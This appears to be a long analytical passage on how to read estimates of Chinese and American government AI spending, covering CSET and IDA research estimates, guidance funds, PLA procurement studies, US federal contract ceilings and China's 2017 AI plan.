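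If China had spent $20 billion, or 138 billion yuan, on AI, that would have been 22 percent of its civilian and military R&D, which totaled about 622 billion yuan even with all the unexplained money counted as military. That share is more than twice the highest in the table, and China was also paying for aircraft, vaccines, a space station and much else. Large hidden spending could still undermine this argument, but Acharya and Arnold think officials under pressure to raise research spending are more likely to report too much than too little.

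### Where the width comes from

The top of the range is about four times the bottom, a gap of 44 billion yuan. Applied research accounts for 26 billion of the gap, the military for nearly 17 billion, and basic research for little more than 1 billion. Better data on the NSFC's basic research grants would therefore hardly narrow the estimate.

Most of the range in the estimates comes from which words count as AI. Acharya and Arnold reviewed 40 calls from the key programmes, with 594 sub-projects and 13.6 billion yuan of planned spending. Under a strict rule, a sub-project counted only if its own description mentioned AI, intelligent systems or a recognised AI method, and 22 qualified (3.7 percent). Under a generous rule, words such as "smart", "robot" or "autonomous" in the description of either the sub-project or its programme were enough, and 85 qualified (14.3 percent).

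Both rules make obvious mistakes. The generous rule counts everything in a programme on intelligent robots, including hardware that may involve no new work on AI. The strict rule misses projects because the descriptions are so short. Its list contained many machine learning terms, from "neural network" to "reinforcement learning", and none of them matched. The descriptions didn't name techniques, so a team could have planned to spend its whole grant on neural networks without being counted.

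Acharya and Arnold also had to convert shares of projects into shares of money. The calls gave a budget for each programme but not for each sub-project, so they split each programme's money equally among its sub-projects. This turned the two shares into 3 and 13 percent. They then lowered the 13 to 10 because they thought the generous rule included too much.

That last adjustment is reasonable, but it lowers the high estimate by 11 billion yuan, almost as much as the entire low estimate. If the share stays at 13 percent, applied research on AI rises to 48 billion yuan and the top of the range rises to about 69 billion yuan ($10 billion).

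Counting all the unexplained money as military, by contrast, raises the estimates. Only 88 billion yuan of that money was central government spending, and the rest was local. (An endnote gives the local part as 300 billion yuan, which must be a slip, since the two together would exceed the 308.8 billion total.) If only the central part was military, estimated military R&D falls to about 53 billion yuan, and the range for all AI research becomes 12 to 44 billion yuan, or $1.8 to 6.4 billion. The low end barely changes, but the published low estimate was never a true minimum, because it also counts all the unexplained money as military.

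### How $70 billion became state research money

Acharya and Arnold were arguing against a much larger estimate. In July 2018, General VeraLinn Jamieson of the US Air Force told an audience at an Air Force Association event that "total spending" on AI systems in China had been $12 billion in 2017 and would grow to at least $70 billion by 2020, which implies growth of about 80 percent a year. The method behind the estimate is not public.

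Total spending on AI systems includes whatever anyone in the country pays for them, so a bank's software and a city's cameras would both count. Jamieson mentioned neither research nor public money. But a year later an opinion article in The Hill referred to "China's spending on AI" and compared the $70 billion with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon planned for AI research in fiscal 2020, a ratio of more than 17 to 1. The wording made all spending within China look like spending by the Chinese government, and the comparison made it look like research spending. Checking the quotation against the speech would not have revealed the error, because the number was copied correctly.

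It would have been better to compare the $70 billion figure for state AI research spending with China's own accounts. China reported about $63 billion of public R&D under the civilian headings in 2018, for all fields of science. That was 10 percent more than the year before, and at the same growth rate it would have reached about $77 billion in 2020. Spending $70 billion on AI research would have taken about nine-tenths of that.

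The claim mattered to the debate over American budgets. South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* observed that a lower estimate, if accurate, would undercut some assumptions behind calls for more US investment. President Trump had ordered agencies in February 2019 to prioritize AI in their research spending, and a government commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had declared that China was investing more than the United States. Neither the order nor the commission's statement necessarily depended on the $70 billion figure, and there were other reasons to spend more.

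CSET's estimate doesn't show which government spent more. For fiscal 2020, the United States planned nearly $1 billion of civilian AI research on top of the Pentagon's $4 billion. That total of about $5 billion falls in the middle of CSET's range for China, so China could have spent anywhere from less than half as much to well over one and a half times as much. Acharya and Arnold claim only that China was probably not dramatically outspending the United States.

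### A count that allows comparison

In *A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures*, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, Colvin, Babou and colleagues (2019) examined which Chinese sums can fairly be compared with American ones. They suspected that few could. One of their examples was a $15 billion fund for the AI industry announced by the city of Tianjin, which commentators had compared with US federal research budgets. The American figures were annual central government funding for research. The Tianjin fund did not appear to be annual, centrally funded or for research, and the city had announced it but not yet paid it out.

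*A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses four tests to decide which spending to count. The money must come from the central government, mainly support AI, mainly support R&D, and be likely to be spent. For the last test, the paper grades each sum as actual (already spent), estimated (probably being spent), budgeted (planned for an established programme) or aspirational (announced, with doubtful prospects). These grades suit any Chinese spending figure, not only those for AI.

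Three channels had AI spending that was at least partly comparable. The NSFC had $32 million of comparable spending in 2018. The key programmes had $24 million, which is only partly comparable because their documents often don't show whether a central or a local body is paying. A national AI "megaproject" added $82 million, also partly comparable. The total, $138 million, is IDA's lower bound for spending on civilian AI research in China and is less than a tenth of CSET's lowest figure for the same spending.

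The CSET estimate is higher than that of Colvin and colleagues mostly because it covers more spending. The NSFC and the key programmes make up about 10 percent of the R&D money that Chinese governments spend outside defence. Colvin and colleagues refused to assume that the other 90 percent devoted the same share to AI, with good reason, since both teams had searched where they already knew there was AI. Colvin and colleagues calculated that CSET's method would give $211 to $452 million for the same three channels, between one and a half and a little over three times their own estimate. CSET's total reaches billions only because Acharya and Arnold scale up from such channels to all public research and add an allowance for the military.

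The rest of the gap comes from the definition of AI. Colvin and colleagues used the definition behind NITRD's yearly totals for the United States, which puts each project in a single category. Research on a robot that uses machine vision counts as robotics, and AI that defends a network counts as cyber security. Their keyword search of the key programmes found 61 projects, but when they read the descriptions, only 11 were mainly about AI. Another 33 fitted other categories, such as data management or robotics, and the remaining 17 apparently fitted none.

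These rules also reduce the American figure. The fiscal 2020 request had $654.4 million in the AI category and another $319.1 million of AI work in other categories. The right comparison for the Chinese figure of $138 million is therefore the $654.4 million, not the "nearly $1 billion" that officials often quoted. Even this ratio doesn't show that Washington spent more, because the American figure covers the civilian agencies, while the Chinese figure covers only three channels.

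IDA estimated AI's share of the key programmes at 0.7 percent, compared with CSET's 3 to 10 percent. Replacing 3 percent with 0.7 percent in CSET's calculation lowers the bottom of the range from 13.5 billion yuan to about 5 billion, or $0.7 billion. Colvin and colleagues would reject that extrapolation, but it shows how much a change of definition alone can alter the estimate.

Their lower bound is also uncertain. The $82 million, more than half of the total, is a share of the 870 million yuan that the megaproject budgeted for 16 research tasks. They judged ten of the tasks to be AI and assumed that all 16 would receive the same amount. Megaproject grants also run for three to five years, so some of this money belongs to years after 2018.

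Colvin and colleagues at IDA concluded that nobody could make a credible national estimate of China's civilian AI research spending from public sources. Acharya and Arnold at CSET thought a crude one was possible. Which view to follow depends on the decision at hand. A government that wants to know whether its rival is spending $5 billion or $70 billion can use CSET's estimate, because no plausible error in it is large enough to matter. IDA's conclusion is the sounder guide for a government that wants to know whether its rival outspends it.

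### Money that funds announce and money that they invest

The largest and least reliable figures in this field come from guidance funds, which use public and outside money to buy stakes in businesses. By the end of 2018, China had more than a thousand of these funds, with combined targets of over $1.7 trillion.

Acharya and Arnold estimated how much guidance funds could have invested in AI in 2018. They picked 48 large funds that seemed to focus on AI or on strategic and emerging technologies, with targets totaling $628 billion. Reports suggested that guidance funds in general had raised no more than a third of what they announced, so these 48 would have had at most $209 billion. The "Big Fund", a national semiconductor fund, had been investing about a fifth of its capital each year. At that pace, the 48 funds would have invested about $40 billion in 2018. If 5 to 20 percent of that went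 to AI, AI received $2 to 8 billion that year. The $628 billion in targets is 78 to 314 times that amount.

Each step tends to make the estimate too high. Some of the 48 funds had only been announced that year and were unlikely to have raised a third of their targets. Most guidance funds also invest more slowly than the Big Fund, taking up to ten years. If the funds invest a tenth of their capital per year, the same calculation gives $1 to 4 billion.

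IDA tried to check the result against figures for venture investment. AI start-ups worldwide received about $20 billion in 2018, of which some 29 percent, or $6 billion, went to Chinese firms. Colvin and colleagues treated $6 billion as a ceiling on what guidance funds could have invested, which would rule out the top of CSET's range. But that ceiling depends on databases of venture deals. The Next Web (2026) reports a warning in the AI Index, a yearly survey from Stanford University, that such databases leave out guidance funds and so probably understate China's spending on AI. The true sum may therefore have been above $6 billion.

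Guidance fund investments are not research spending in the usual sense, because a company that sells a stake to a fund can spend the money on marketing or new offices as well as engineers. Acharya and Arnold therefore left these funds out of their main estimate. An analyst who includes them for China should, for consistency, include venture capital for the United States. Acharya and Arnold expected that comparison to favour the United States.

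Local targets deserve particular suspicion. A fund in Hubei province aimed to raise 1 trillion yuan, about a third of the province's annual output. Shanghai's AI fund opened in August 2019 with a tenth of its planned $15 billion. Colvin and colleagues found that Tianjin's AI fund seemed to focus mostly on robotics, with 30 percent reserved for smart manufacturing. Local officials win promotion by advancing national goals, so an inflated target is fair evidence of what they believe Beijing wants, even when it is a poor guide to what they can pay.

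### The figures for 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since traced guidance fund money to the firms that received it. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* summarises a 2024 working paper by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who followed investments from 1,863 government funds through 6,514 intermediate funds. They found $912 billion of investment over about a decade, with 23 percent going to AI-related firms, which would be about $210 billion. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* gives the AI Index's figure of $184 billion from 2000 to 2023. If most of that was invested in the last ten years of the period, the yearly average is around $18 billion, well above the $2 to 8 billion that Acharya and Arnold calculated for 2018.

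Some of the difference may be growth, but the two estimates also count different things. Acharya and Arnold estimated what share of the funds' investments went to AI activity. The newer figure includes all the money that went to any AI-related firm, whatever the firm did with it. The Stanford summary lists 1.4 million AI-related firms and, separately, about 9,000 AI firms that the researchers identified from keywords in business registrations. Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026) cites a government institute that counted just over 6,600 AI companies in June 2026. Most of the 1.4 million must be businesses that use AI or mention it, so the earlier problem with using keywords to classify projects now applies to firms.

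The $184 billion is also not comparable with the US total in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which counts $20.4 billion of federal grants and contracts for AI from 2013 to 2024, including about $5.9 billion in 2024 alone. The Chinese money bought shares in companies, while the US money paid mostly for university and medical research, and the report has no count of Chinese grants and contracts. The nine-to-one ratio between the two totals therefore doesn't show that China outspends the United States by that much.

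Beijing has set up two new national funds since then. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, which is based partly on interviews with Chinese investors, reports that ministries created a 60 billion yuan National AI Industry Investment Fund in January 2025. Less than a year later, they launched a 100 billion yuan venture guidance fund for several priority sectors, including AI. The second fund is meant to draw in 1 trillion yuan over its lifetime. If that takes twenty years, it averages 50 billion yuan a year across all the sectors.

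Analysts can easily count this money twice. Part of the AI fund came out of the third round of the Big Fund, so adding the two inflates the total. The venture fund supplies capital to three regional funds of 30 to 47 billion yuan each, which pass money to smaller funds that private investors usually run. Adding up the announced sizes at every level counts the same yuan repeatedly.

For guidance funds as a whole, Wang distinguishes between the funds' targets, the amounts investors have promised, and the amounts they have paid in, which many commentators conflate. Excluding infrastructure partnerships, 2,023 funds had a combined target of 10.39 trillion yuan and commitments of 6.44 trillion, or 62 percent of the target. Investors had paid in less than they had committed.

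The Chinese state has been moving technology costs off its own budget and onto others. In *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, a RAND study, DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026) found that direct subsidies, tax breaks and government procurement had levelled off or fallen since about 2022 as local finances tightened. The government now relies more on guidance funds, directed credit and orders to firms. A foreign reader who tracked only subsidies would wrongly conclude that Beijing was losing interest in technology.

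It is hard to say whose spending counts as the state's. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* cites a forecast that leading technology companies, including the three big state-owned telecoms operators, would invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025. IDA treated all Chinese companies as businesses rather than as part of the state, because outsiders can't tell which of their investments officials ordered. That rule is consistent, but it leaves out more of China's AI effort now than it did in 2018.

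Purely commercial spending is larger still. *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group that 13 listed companies will spend 932 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in 2026 and more than 1.2 trillion in 2027. Xinhua's figure for the size of China's AI industry in 2025 is also about 1.2 trillion yuan, and China's planned public spending on all science and technology that year was 1.24 trillion. Someone who remembers only "1.2 trillion for AI" could make the same mistake with any of these three figures as was made with the $70 billion.

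There are few recent figures for the Chinese state's own AI spending. Tech Wire Asia reports a Bank of America forecast that the government would put up to 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) into AI capital spending in 2025. That figure is an upper limit, and it covers things such as data centres rather than research. It would equal about a third of the science and technology budget, so much of the money would probably have to come from outside that budget. The intelligence company Recorded Future judged in early 2025 that China's government-led funding for AI likely exceeded that of the US federal and state governments. This is plausible if guidance funds count as government funding, but much less certain otherwise.

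| Figure | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 60 billion yuan | National AI Industry Investment Fund | Announced size |
| 1 trillion yuan | Money the national venture fund is meant to draw in | Target |
| 6.44 trillion yuan | Guidance funds in all sectors, to the end of 2024 | Committed, not all paid in |
| $184 billion | Guidance fund money for AI-related firms, 2000–2023 | Estimate of money invested |
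| 400 billion yuan | State capital spending on AI, 2025 | Forecast, upper limit |
| 932 billion yuan | AI infrastructure of 13 listed companies, 2026 | Forecast of company money |
| 426.42 billion yuan | Central science and technology budget, 2026 | Plan |
| 540.8 billion yuan | Science and technology, all governments, January to July 2026 | Paid |

Only the last row is certainly money that governments have paid, and it covers every field of science.

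CSET's method can at least show how much spending could have grown. Luong (2024), in testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress, still described the key programmes as one way for the Chinese government to channel money into AI research, so the method would still draw its samples from much the same sources. Planned public spending on science and technology in 2025 was about 49 percent above actual spending in 2018. If nothing else had changed, the old range would grow to between 20 and 86 billion yuan, or $3 to 12 billion. But AI's share of research has surely risen since 2018. If it has only doubled, the range becomes $6 to 24 billion. Acharya and Arnold could rule out spending of tens of billions of dollars in 2018, but an analyst who draws the same conclusion today needs new evidence.

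## Reading procurement records

Procurement records, the documents a government publishes when it buys things, can show some of what a military is trying to build, which even a good estimate of total spending can't. In a request for proposals (RFP), a buyer describes what it wants and invites bids. An award notice names the winner and often gives the price. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) found that the PLA's ground force placed a $900,000 order for "drone swarm targets" in October 2020. No budget line in China is that specific, although the contract doesn't make clear what the army would do with the swarm.

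Procurement records are closer to what Jervis calls an index than a minister's speech is, because buyers write them for suppliers rather than foreign governments. But the PLA still decides which purchases to publish.

### From 66,207 records to $1.6 billion

*Harnessed Lightning* is the first of three CSET studies of PLA purchasing. Its description of the PLA is now six years old, but it shows each step analysts take to get from procurement notices to a claim about a country.

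| Step | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Gathered notices that PLA units and state-owned defence companies issued from 30 March to 1 December 2020 | 66,207 records |
| Select | Kept equipment awards with public details | 18,354 contracts |
| Filter | Searched contract names for 14 keywords, such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm" | 523 contracts |
| Label | Read the matches and dropped 180 that had no clear link to AI | 343 contracts |
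| Group | Sorted the rest by military use | Seven uses, plus "other" |
| Add up | Totalled the contracts that gave a price | 205 contracts, about $49 million |
| Extrapolate | Scaled up to all PLA equipment spending | More than $1.6 billion a year |

The researchers had to label the records by hand because, as with research grants, keywords also matched irrelevant entries. "Learning" matched military education as well as machine learning. They kept off-the-shelf drones and intelligent weather monitoring, and removed drone moulds and "intelligent welding systems".

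Autonomous vehicles made up the largest group, with 121 contracts, followed by intelligence and surveillance with 63. Maintenance and logistics had 38, information and electronic warfare 29, training 22, command and control 15, and target recognition 14. To check these labels, Fedasiuk and colleagues also sorted the contracts with Elicit, an AI research assistant. Its labels matched theirs half the time, and 62 percent of the time after they had revised some labels. Where disagreement remained, they kept their own. The order of the smaller groups could therefore easily change. In their conclusion, Fedasiuk and colleagues write that a plurality of the contracts concerned information operations and the electromagnetic spectrum, though they counted only 29 of 343 in that group.

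The $1.6 billion figure appears to come from multiplying China's estimated spending on military equipment by AI's share of the public contracts. China's official defence budget for 2021 was $209 billion, and about 41 percent of the budget went to equipment in 2017, the last year with detailed figures. That gives $86 billion for equipment. AI accounted for 1.9 percent of the public contracts, and 1.9 percent of $86 billion is $1.6 billion.

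The $1.6 billion estimate is weak because 1.9 percent is a share of contracts, not of money. The two shares are equal only if the average AI contract costs as much as the average contract overall. The AI contracts with a listed price averaged $240,000, and the largest cost $3 million. At a rate of 343 in eight months, the PLA would sign about 515 a year. These would have to average $3.1 million each to total $1.6 billion, which is more than the largest listed price in the sample. At the average listed price, they would total about $125 million, so more than nine-tenths of the estimate is spending that nobody observed.

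Fedasiuk and colleagues called their estimate a floor because they expected the most expensive AI projects to be classified, and because contracts for finished equipment leave out much research. But the equipment budget also pays for destroyers and missiles, and AI may be a tiny part of their cost. If so, the true figure could be lower than the estimate.

The result also depends on which buyers are included. Most of the 18,354 contracts came from state-owned companies and research institutes rather than the armed services. In the five main services, 5 percent of contracts (188 of 3,726) concerned AI, which would give an estimate of $4.3 billion a year. Among the other buyers, the share was 1.1 percent, which would give $0.9 billion.

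The study then paired its $1.6 billion with $2.7 billion, Acharya and Arnold's upper limit for Chinese military AI research in 2018, and judged that China probably spent about as much as the US military. The first figure covers equipment purchases and the second covers research, so the two don't form a range. For the US, the study cited estimates of $0.8 to $1.3 billion for AI in 2020, plus $1.7 to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. Since more than a third of the Chinese contracts were for vehicles, the fairer comparison is with the sum of the US estimates, $2.5 to $4.8 billion.

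Little of this appeared in press coverage. The South China Morning Post reported that China's military spending on AI might equal or exceed America's. The study had also found that only 22 of the PLA's 273 known AI suppliers faced US trade restrictions, but the newspaper reported that only 22 were free of them.

### Who sells to the PLA, and what it asks for

The second study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), identified 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024 to find out who supplies the PLA. The researchers classified each notice twice, by keywords in its title and with a language model, and a person resolved disagreements. The notices named 1,560 winners. The study looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts, counting a subsidiary's contracts as its parent company's.

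The largest individual suppliers by number of contracts were still state-owned defence companies and the institutes close to them. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92 contracts and the electronics group CETC won 90, far more than any other supplier. But companies that declare no state ownership won 764 contracts in total, more than state-owned companies or research institutions did. State-owned companies won more money, though, with $243 million of the roughly $387 million that these 338 suppliers won at known prices, and their average contract was more than four times as large.

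In 2020, by contrast, private companies won 61 percent of the AI contracts, and no supplier won more than four. The market may have changed, but the method also changed. Crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent companies makes big groups look bigger, and excluding the 1,222 organisations that won only one contract probably removes many small firms.

McFaul and colleagues counted 1,039 notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, and they conclude that the PLA significantly expanded its AI purchasing. (They call the increase in notices 16 percent, but it is 20 percent.) The 1,249 can't be compared with the 343 of 2020 to show that purchases more than tripled, because the later study used hundreds of keywords, including "data", "software" and "server".

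The 2,090 notices with a price in the later study add up to $535.5 million. If the notices without a price cost the same on average, and allowing for some missing records in early 2023, public purchases come to roughly $400 million a year. That is a quarter of the older estimate of $1.6 billion for 2020, even though the later study uses a broader definition of AI and follows several more years of growth. The rest of the estimated spending may be secret, but the newer records provide no evidence of that.

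The third study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), is the best source on what the PLA wants. It draws on more than 9,000 AI-related RFPs from the same two years. A language model translated the RFPs, and the researchers read a large subset on command, intelligence, communications, cyber operations and targeting.

Some requests are detailed. One is for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another describes a library of faked video, audio and images that would draw on sources in at least ten languages. Many concern finding submarines by sonar or working out what a satellite can do. The researchers infer from these requests that the PLA wants to offset American strengths at sea and in space, and to speed up its commanders' decisions. Most budgets were small and deadlines of three to six months were common,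 so the researchers think the PLA was experimenting and expected little from each project. On that reading, only a cluster of requests is evidence of a priority, because a single one suggests only curiosity.

All three studies describe many small purchases and an effort to reach firms outside the old defence industry. The first and third also report the undersea interest, though the 2020 evidence was thin. The researchers had only five contracts for autonomous underwater vehicles and also relied on PLA writings and company advertisements. The 2026 study counted some requests for ocean data that didn't mention AI, because the data could one day feed an AI system.

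The two studies differ most over command. Fedasiuk and colleagues wrote that purchasing data did not show command and control to be a priority, despite its importance in PLA doctrine, while Probasco and colleagues give decision support for commanders a leading place. Perhaps the PLA's interest grew as language models improved, or RFPs may show this interest better than awards do. The 2026 study can't settle the matter because it gives no counts by category, so a reader cannot compare its "numerous requests" with the 4 percent figure from 2020. The omission is reasonable, since many requests involve several tasks and others are too vague to classify.

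### What the public records leave out

None of the 9,000 requests was for a major weapons system. China buys warships, missiles and combat aircraft, so it must buy them through channels these records don't cover. The 2020 collection gives some idea of the scale, since about a quarter of its records were marked confidential or secret, and the researchers had only limited information about them.

The PLA's public requests for proposals (RFPs) are a biased sample of its procurement. It publishes them partly to attract companies that have never worked for it, so they lean toward things such companies can make. One base security request listed more than 1,000 cameras, over 250 drones and over 130 pairs of translation glasses. Ranking the PLA's priorities by the number of public requests could put base security above nuclear missiles.

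A request also describes only what the buyer wants. One was for face recognition cameras that would make a false match less than once in ten million times, but that doesn't mean any supplier could build them. Probasco and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the requests led to working systems that the PLA adopted. An award is better evidence because a supplier has agreed to provide the system, but it doesn't prove delivery.

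Suppliers have a strong incentive to exaggerate. Because the 2020 contracts contained so little information about command systems, Fedasiuk and colleagues turned to company advertisements, and they acknowledged that they could not confirm the PLA had bought each product. Impressive images also do not always come from advanced systems. One illustration they included shows a simulated war in the Taiwan Strait that the Chinese Institute of Command and Control made with an $80 commercial computer game.

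Military units may exaggerate too. Xi Jinping has urged the PLA to speed up "intelligentization", its term for adopting AI and related technology, so an officer who wants money has a reason to call a project intelligent. Nearly all the vehicle contracts from 2020 used the word, and the researchers could not tell what kind of intelligence, if any, the machines had. If the label becomes more fashionable, the count rises even when purchases stay the same, which could explain part of the 20 percent rise from 2023 to 2024. The count depends just as much on the search terms. *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), by Datenna, a company that sells such data, used the keywords "smart" and "intelligence" to flag 1,617 tenders among more than 850,000 PLA records, or about 0.2 percent.

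Translation adds doubt. In requests about satellites, "algorithm" may refer to ordinary orbital mechanics, and the Chinese word for "target" can mean any object that a sensor is meant to detect. Probasco and colleagues note both problems and say they included the unclear cases. This is sensible for a survey of what the PLA might be doing, but it makes the list look more aggressive than a strict reading would.

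Other researchers can't easily check these judgements, because the RFPs are no longer online. The study quotes them without citing individual documents, partly because they are sensitive, and invites readers to contact the authors with questions. For the 2020 study, CSET posted the raw contract data for anyone to use.

These faults weaken some conclusions more than others. One genuine document is enough to show that some PLA unit wanted a deepfake system in 2023 or 2024, and the PLA has little apparent reason to forge thousands of tenders to mislead foreigners. The records are neither representative enough to show that the PLA cares more about one thing than another nor complete enough to give a total in dollars.

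### When the absence of a purchase is evidence

None of the three studies describes a purchase of AI for launching nuclear weapons. This may not be a sign of restraint, because the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles, awarded only four public AI contracts in 2020. They covered supply forecasts, robotics, a "smart communications warehouse" and a tethered drone.

The absence of a public notice is almost no evidence of restraint. If a Chinese programme to automate nuclear launch had a one in fifty chance of appearing in a public notice, which is probably generous, an observer would find nothing 98 percent of the time if the programme existed and 100 percent of the time if it did not. That gives a likelihood ratio of 1.02. Someone who began by thinking both cases equally likely would move from 50 to about 50.5 percent in favour of restraint.

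The Rocket Force's four AI contracts also came from a total of only 69 public equipment contracts. Its AI share, 5.8 percent, was above the average for the services, so its low AI count reflects how few contracts it made public overall. Fedasiuk and colleagues did not account for such differences in totals when they judged the air force much less interested in AI than the navy because it had ten AI contracts to the navy's 51. The air force had published only 199 contracts and the navy 1,102, so AI's share was slightly higher in the air force (5.0 percent) than in the navy (4.6 percent).

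The absence of a record means more when the purchase would normally have been public. If a unit had openly bought drone swarm software for years, then stopped publishing those orders while still publishing others, it might have lost interest or moved the work into secret contracts. An analyst would need other evidence to tell which. Before considering either explanation, the analyst must rule out a fault in the data. McFaul and colleagues' dataset is missing a set of contracts from January to April 2023, and anyone who took their monthly chart at face value would wrongly conclude that military interest in AI surged that May.

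### Contract ceilings in American records

The same method works for the United States, whose contract records are far more open. Researchers writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have made three counts of federal contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. Each count gives the total money obligated and the total potential value, or ceiling, which is the most the government may spend under the contracts.

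| Brookings count | Obligated | Potential value | Obligated as a share of potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $261 million | $355 million | 74% |
| 2024 | $675 million | $4.6 billion | 15% |
| 2026 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | 8% |

A foreign reader who mistook the second-to-last column for spending would see a 259-fold rise in four years. The 2024 count shows how such a rise can happen. In *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government*, Larson, Denford and colleagues (2024) found 226 contracts with a ceiling of exactly $15 million and 25 with a ceiling of exactly $30 million. The government had not obligated any money to these contracts, yet they make up $4.1 billion of the $4.6 billion in potential value. Without them, that value would have grown by about 19 percent from the previous count, instead of almost 1,200 percent.

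Larson and colleagues treat a contract's potential value, or ceiling, as a measure of future demand. But they also suspect that officials set these ceilings at the highest amount they had authority to sign for. If so, the $15 million figure reflects signing limits more than any plan to buy AI.

*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) gives the latest count, 1,743 contracts, and reports that obligations rose by 966 percent from the 2024 count. However, the new count covers about two and a half years, while the 2024 report describes its new contracts as coming from a single year. Per year, obligations rose roughly fourfold, to $2.8 billion, which is still rapid growth. The article's breakdown by industry is less reliable because it repeats the 2024 dollar figures, which add up to only about $4 billion of potential value.

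Ceilings also exaggerate the military's share. The Pentagon accounts for 98.9 percent of the potential value in the 2026 count but only 76 percent of the contracts. Denford and colleagues call all other agencies "a rounding error", which is true of the ceilings. For the 2024 count, Time reported that the Pentagon had committed $557 million, or 83 percent of all obligations, compared with its 95 percent share of potential value. Defence dominates either way, but a rival who sees 99 percent will find it harder to believe that Washington has civilian aims for AI.

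The Pentagon's mid-2025 awards to four AI companies show the difference between a ceiling and a payment. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each received an agreement worth up to $200 million, so the ceilings total $800 million. The Pentagon's notice for OpenAI showed just under $2 million obligated at signing, about 1 percent of the maximum. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let its tools be used for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. According to Denford and colleagues, the defence secretary then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which effectively ended its work for the federal government. A table of American military AI spending that listed $200 million for Anthropic would therefore include money that the Pentagon may never pay.

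Keyword searches cause problems in English too. In the first Brookings count, AI Solutions had the most contracts, at 69, and AI Signal Research had the highest potential contract value. Some contracts may therefore have matched because of the company's name rather than the work. Brookings' *Understanding artificial intelligence spending by the U.S. federal government* put the number of contracts in that count at 663, of which 504 had a dollar value, but the later reports give 472.

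Other counts of U.S. government AI contracting disagree about how fast it grew. GovWin's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025), from a market research service, put obligations at $5.6 billion over three years, with growth of only 6 percent. Fortune (2024) found about $670 million in Pentagon AI contracts over the two years after the release of ChatGPT, 20 percent more than in 2021 and 2022. Brookings found that obligations grew by over 150 percent and contract ceilings by almost 1,200 percent. The periods and definitions differ, but all of these figures describe American AI contracting between 2021 and 2024, and a hawk in Beijing could accurately quote the highest.

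Comparing the American and Chinese records makes the problem worse. US ceilings total $91.8 billion, about 170 times the $535.5 million in the PLA's priced award notices, while US obligations total $7.2 billion, about 13 times the PLA figure. Neither ratio measures which military is trying harder, because the American figures include large contracts with major defence firms and the PLA does not disclose its equivalent contracts.

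## Reading plans, strategies and funding calls

A contract notice shows what one military unit wanted to buy. A national plan or strategy covers far more, but the people who write it usually control little funding, so a foreign reader has to judge whether anyone will act on it. Useful clues include who wrote the document and for whom, whether money or a deadline follows, and what changed from the last version.

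National leaders use plans to tell ministries and provinces what they want. A strategy memo contains orders for a single department. In most years the White House sends federal agencies a memo on research priorities before they draw up their budget requests. The memo provides no funding, but anyone can compare it with the requests that follow. Of these documents, calls for proposals are the closest to actual spending, because a research funder uses them to invite scientists to apply by a certain date, often for a stated sum.

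Three Chinese documents and an American one show how much these details vary.

| Document | Author | Written for | Deadlines | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI development plan, 2017 | State Council, China's cabinet | Ministries, provinces and companies | 2020, 2025, 2030 | Targets for industry output, no total for state spending |
| "AI Plus" opinions, 2025 | State Council | Ministries, provinces and companies | 2027, 2030, 2035 | Targets for use, no total for state spending |
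| Five-year plan, 2026 | Communist Party, then the legislature | The whole state | 2030 | No sum in its AI chapters |
| Pentagon AI strategy, 2026 | The defence secretary | Commanders and agency heads | Mostly 7 to 180 days | Sources of funds but no sums |

### The trillion yuan of 2017

The State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. According to the full translation in DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017), the core AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. Related industries were to reach 10 trillion yuan by 2030, when China was also to be the world's main centre of AI innovation.

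All these sums measure what companies produce. The English summary from China's State Council, *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), calls the trillion yuan (then $148 billion) "total output value". Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) describes it as annual revenue, which is close enough. (Caixin's headline overstates the 2025 goal, because the plan expected only some Chinese technologies to lead the world by then.) A bank that bought a fraud detection system would help to meet the target without any state spending.

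Some foreign reports nevertheless turned the target into a spending plan within days. Pachal (2017), in *China thinks it can build better AI than Google*, wrote that China was "willing to bet $150 billion" on AI, with "tons of money" in the headline. The next sentence correctly described the sum as the size of the industry China wanted to create, but anyone who read only the headline and the first line would have taken it for a state budget. RADII's *AI Builds Up in China, Divides US Tech Titans* followed the goal of leading the world by 2030 with the comment "they will spend to get there" and a forecast that AI-related industry would make up 26 percent of China's GDP by then. Beijing did intend to spend money on AI, but readers could not tell how much from a forecast of the industry's size.

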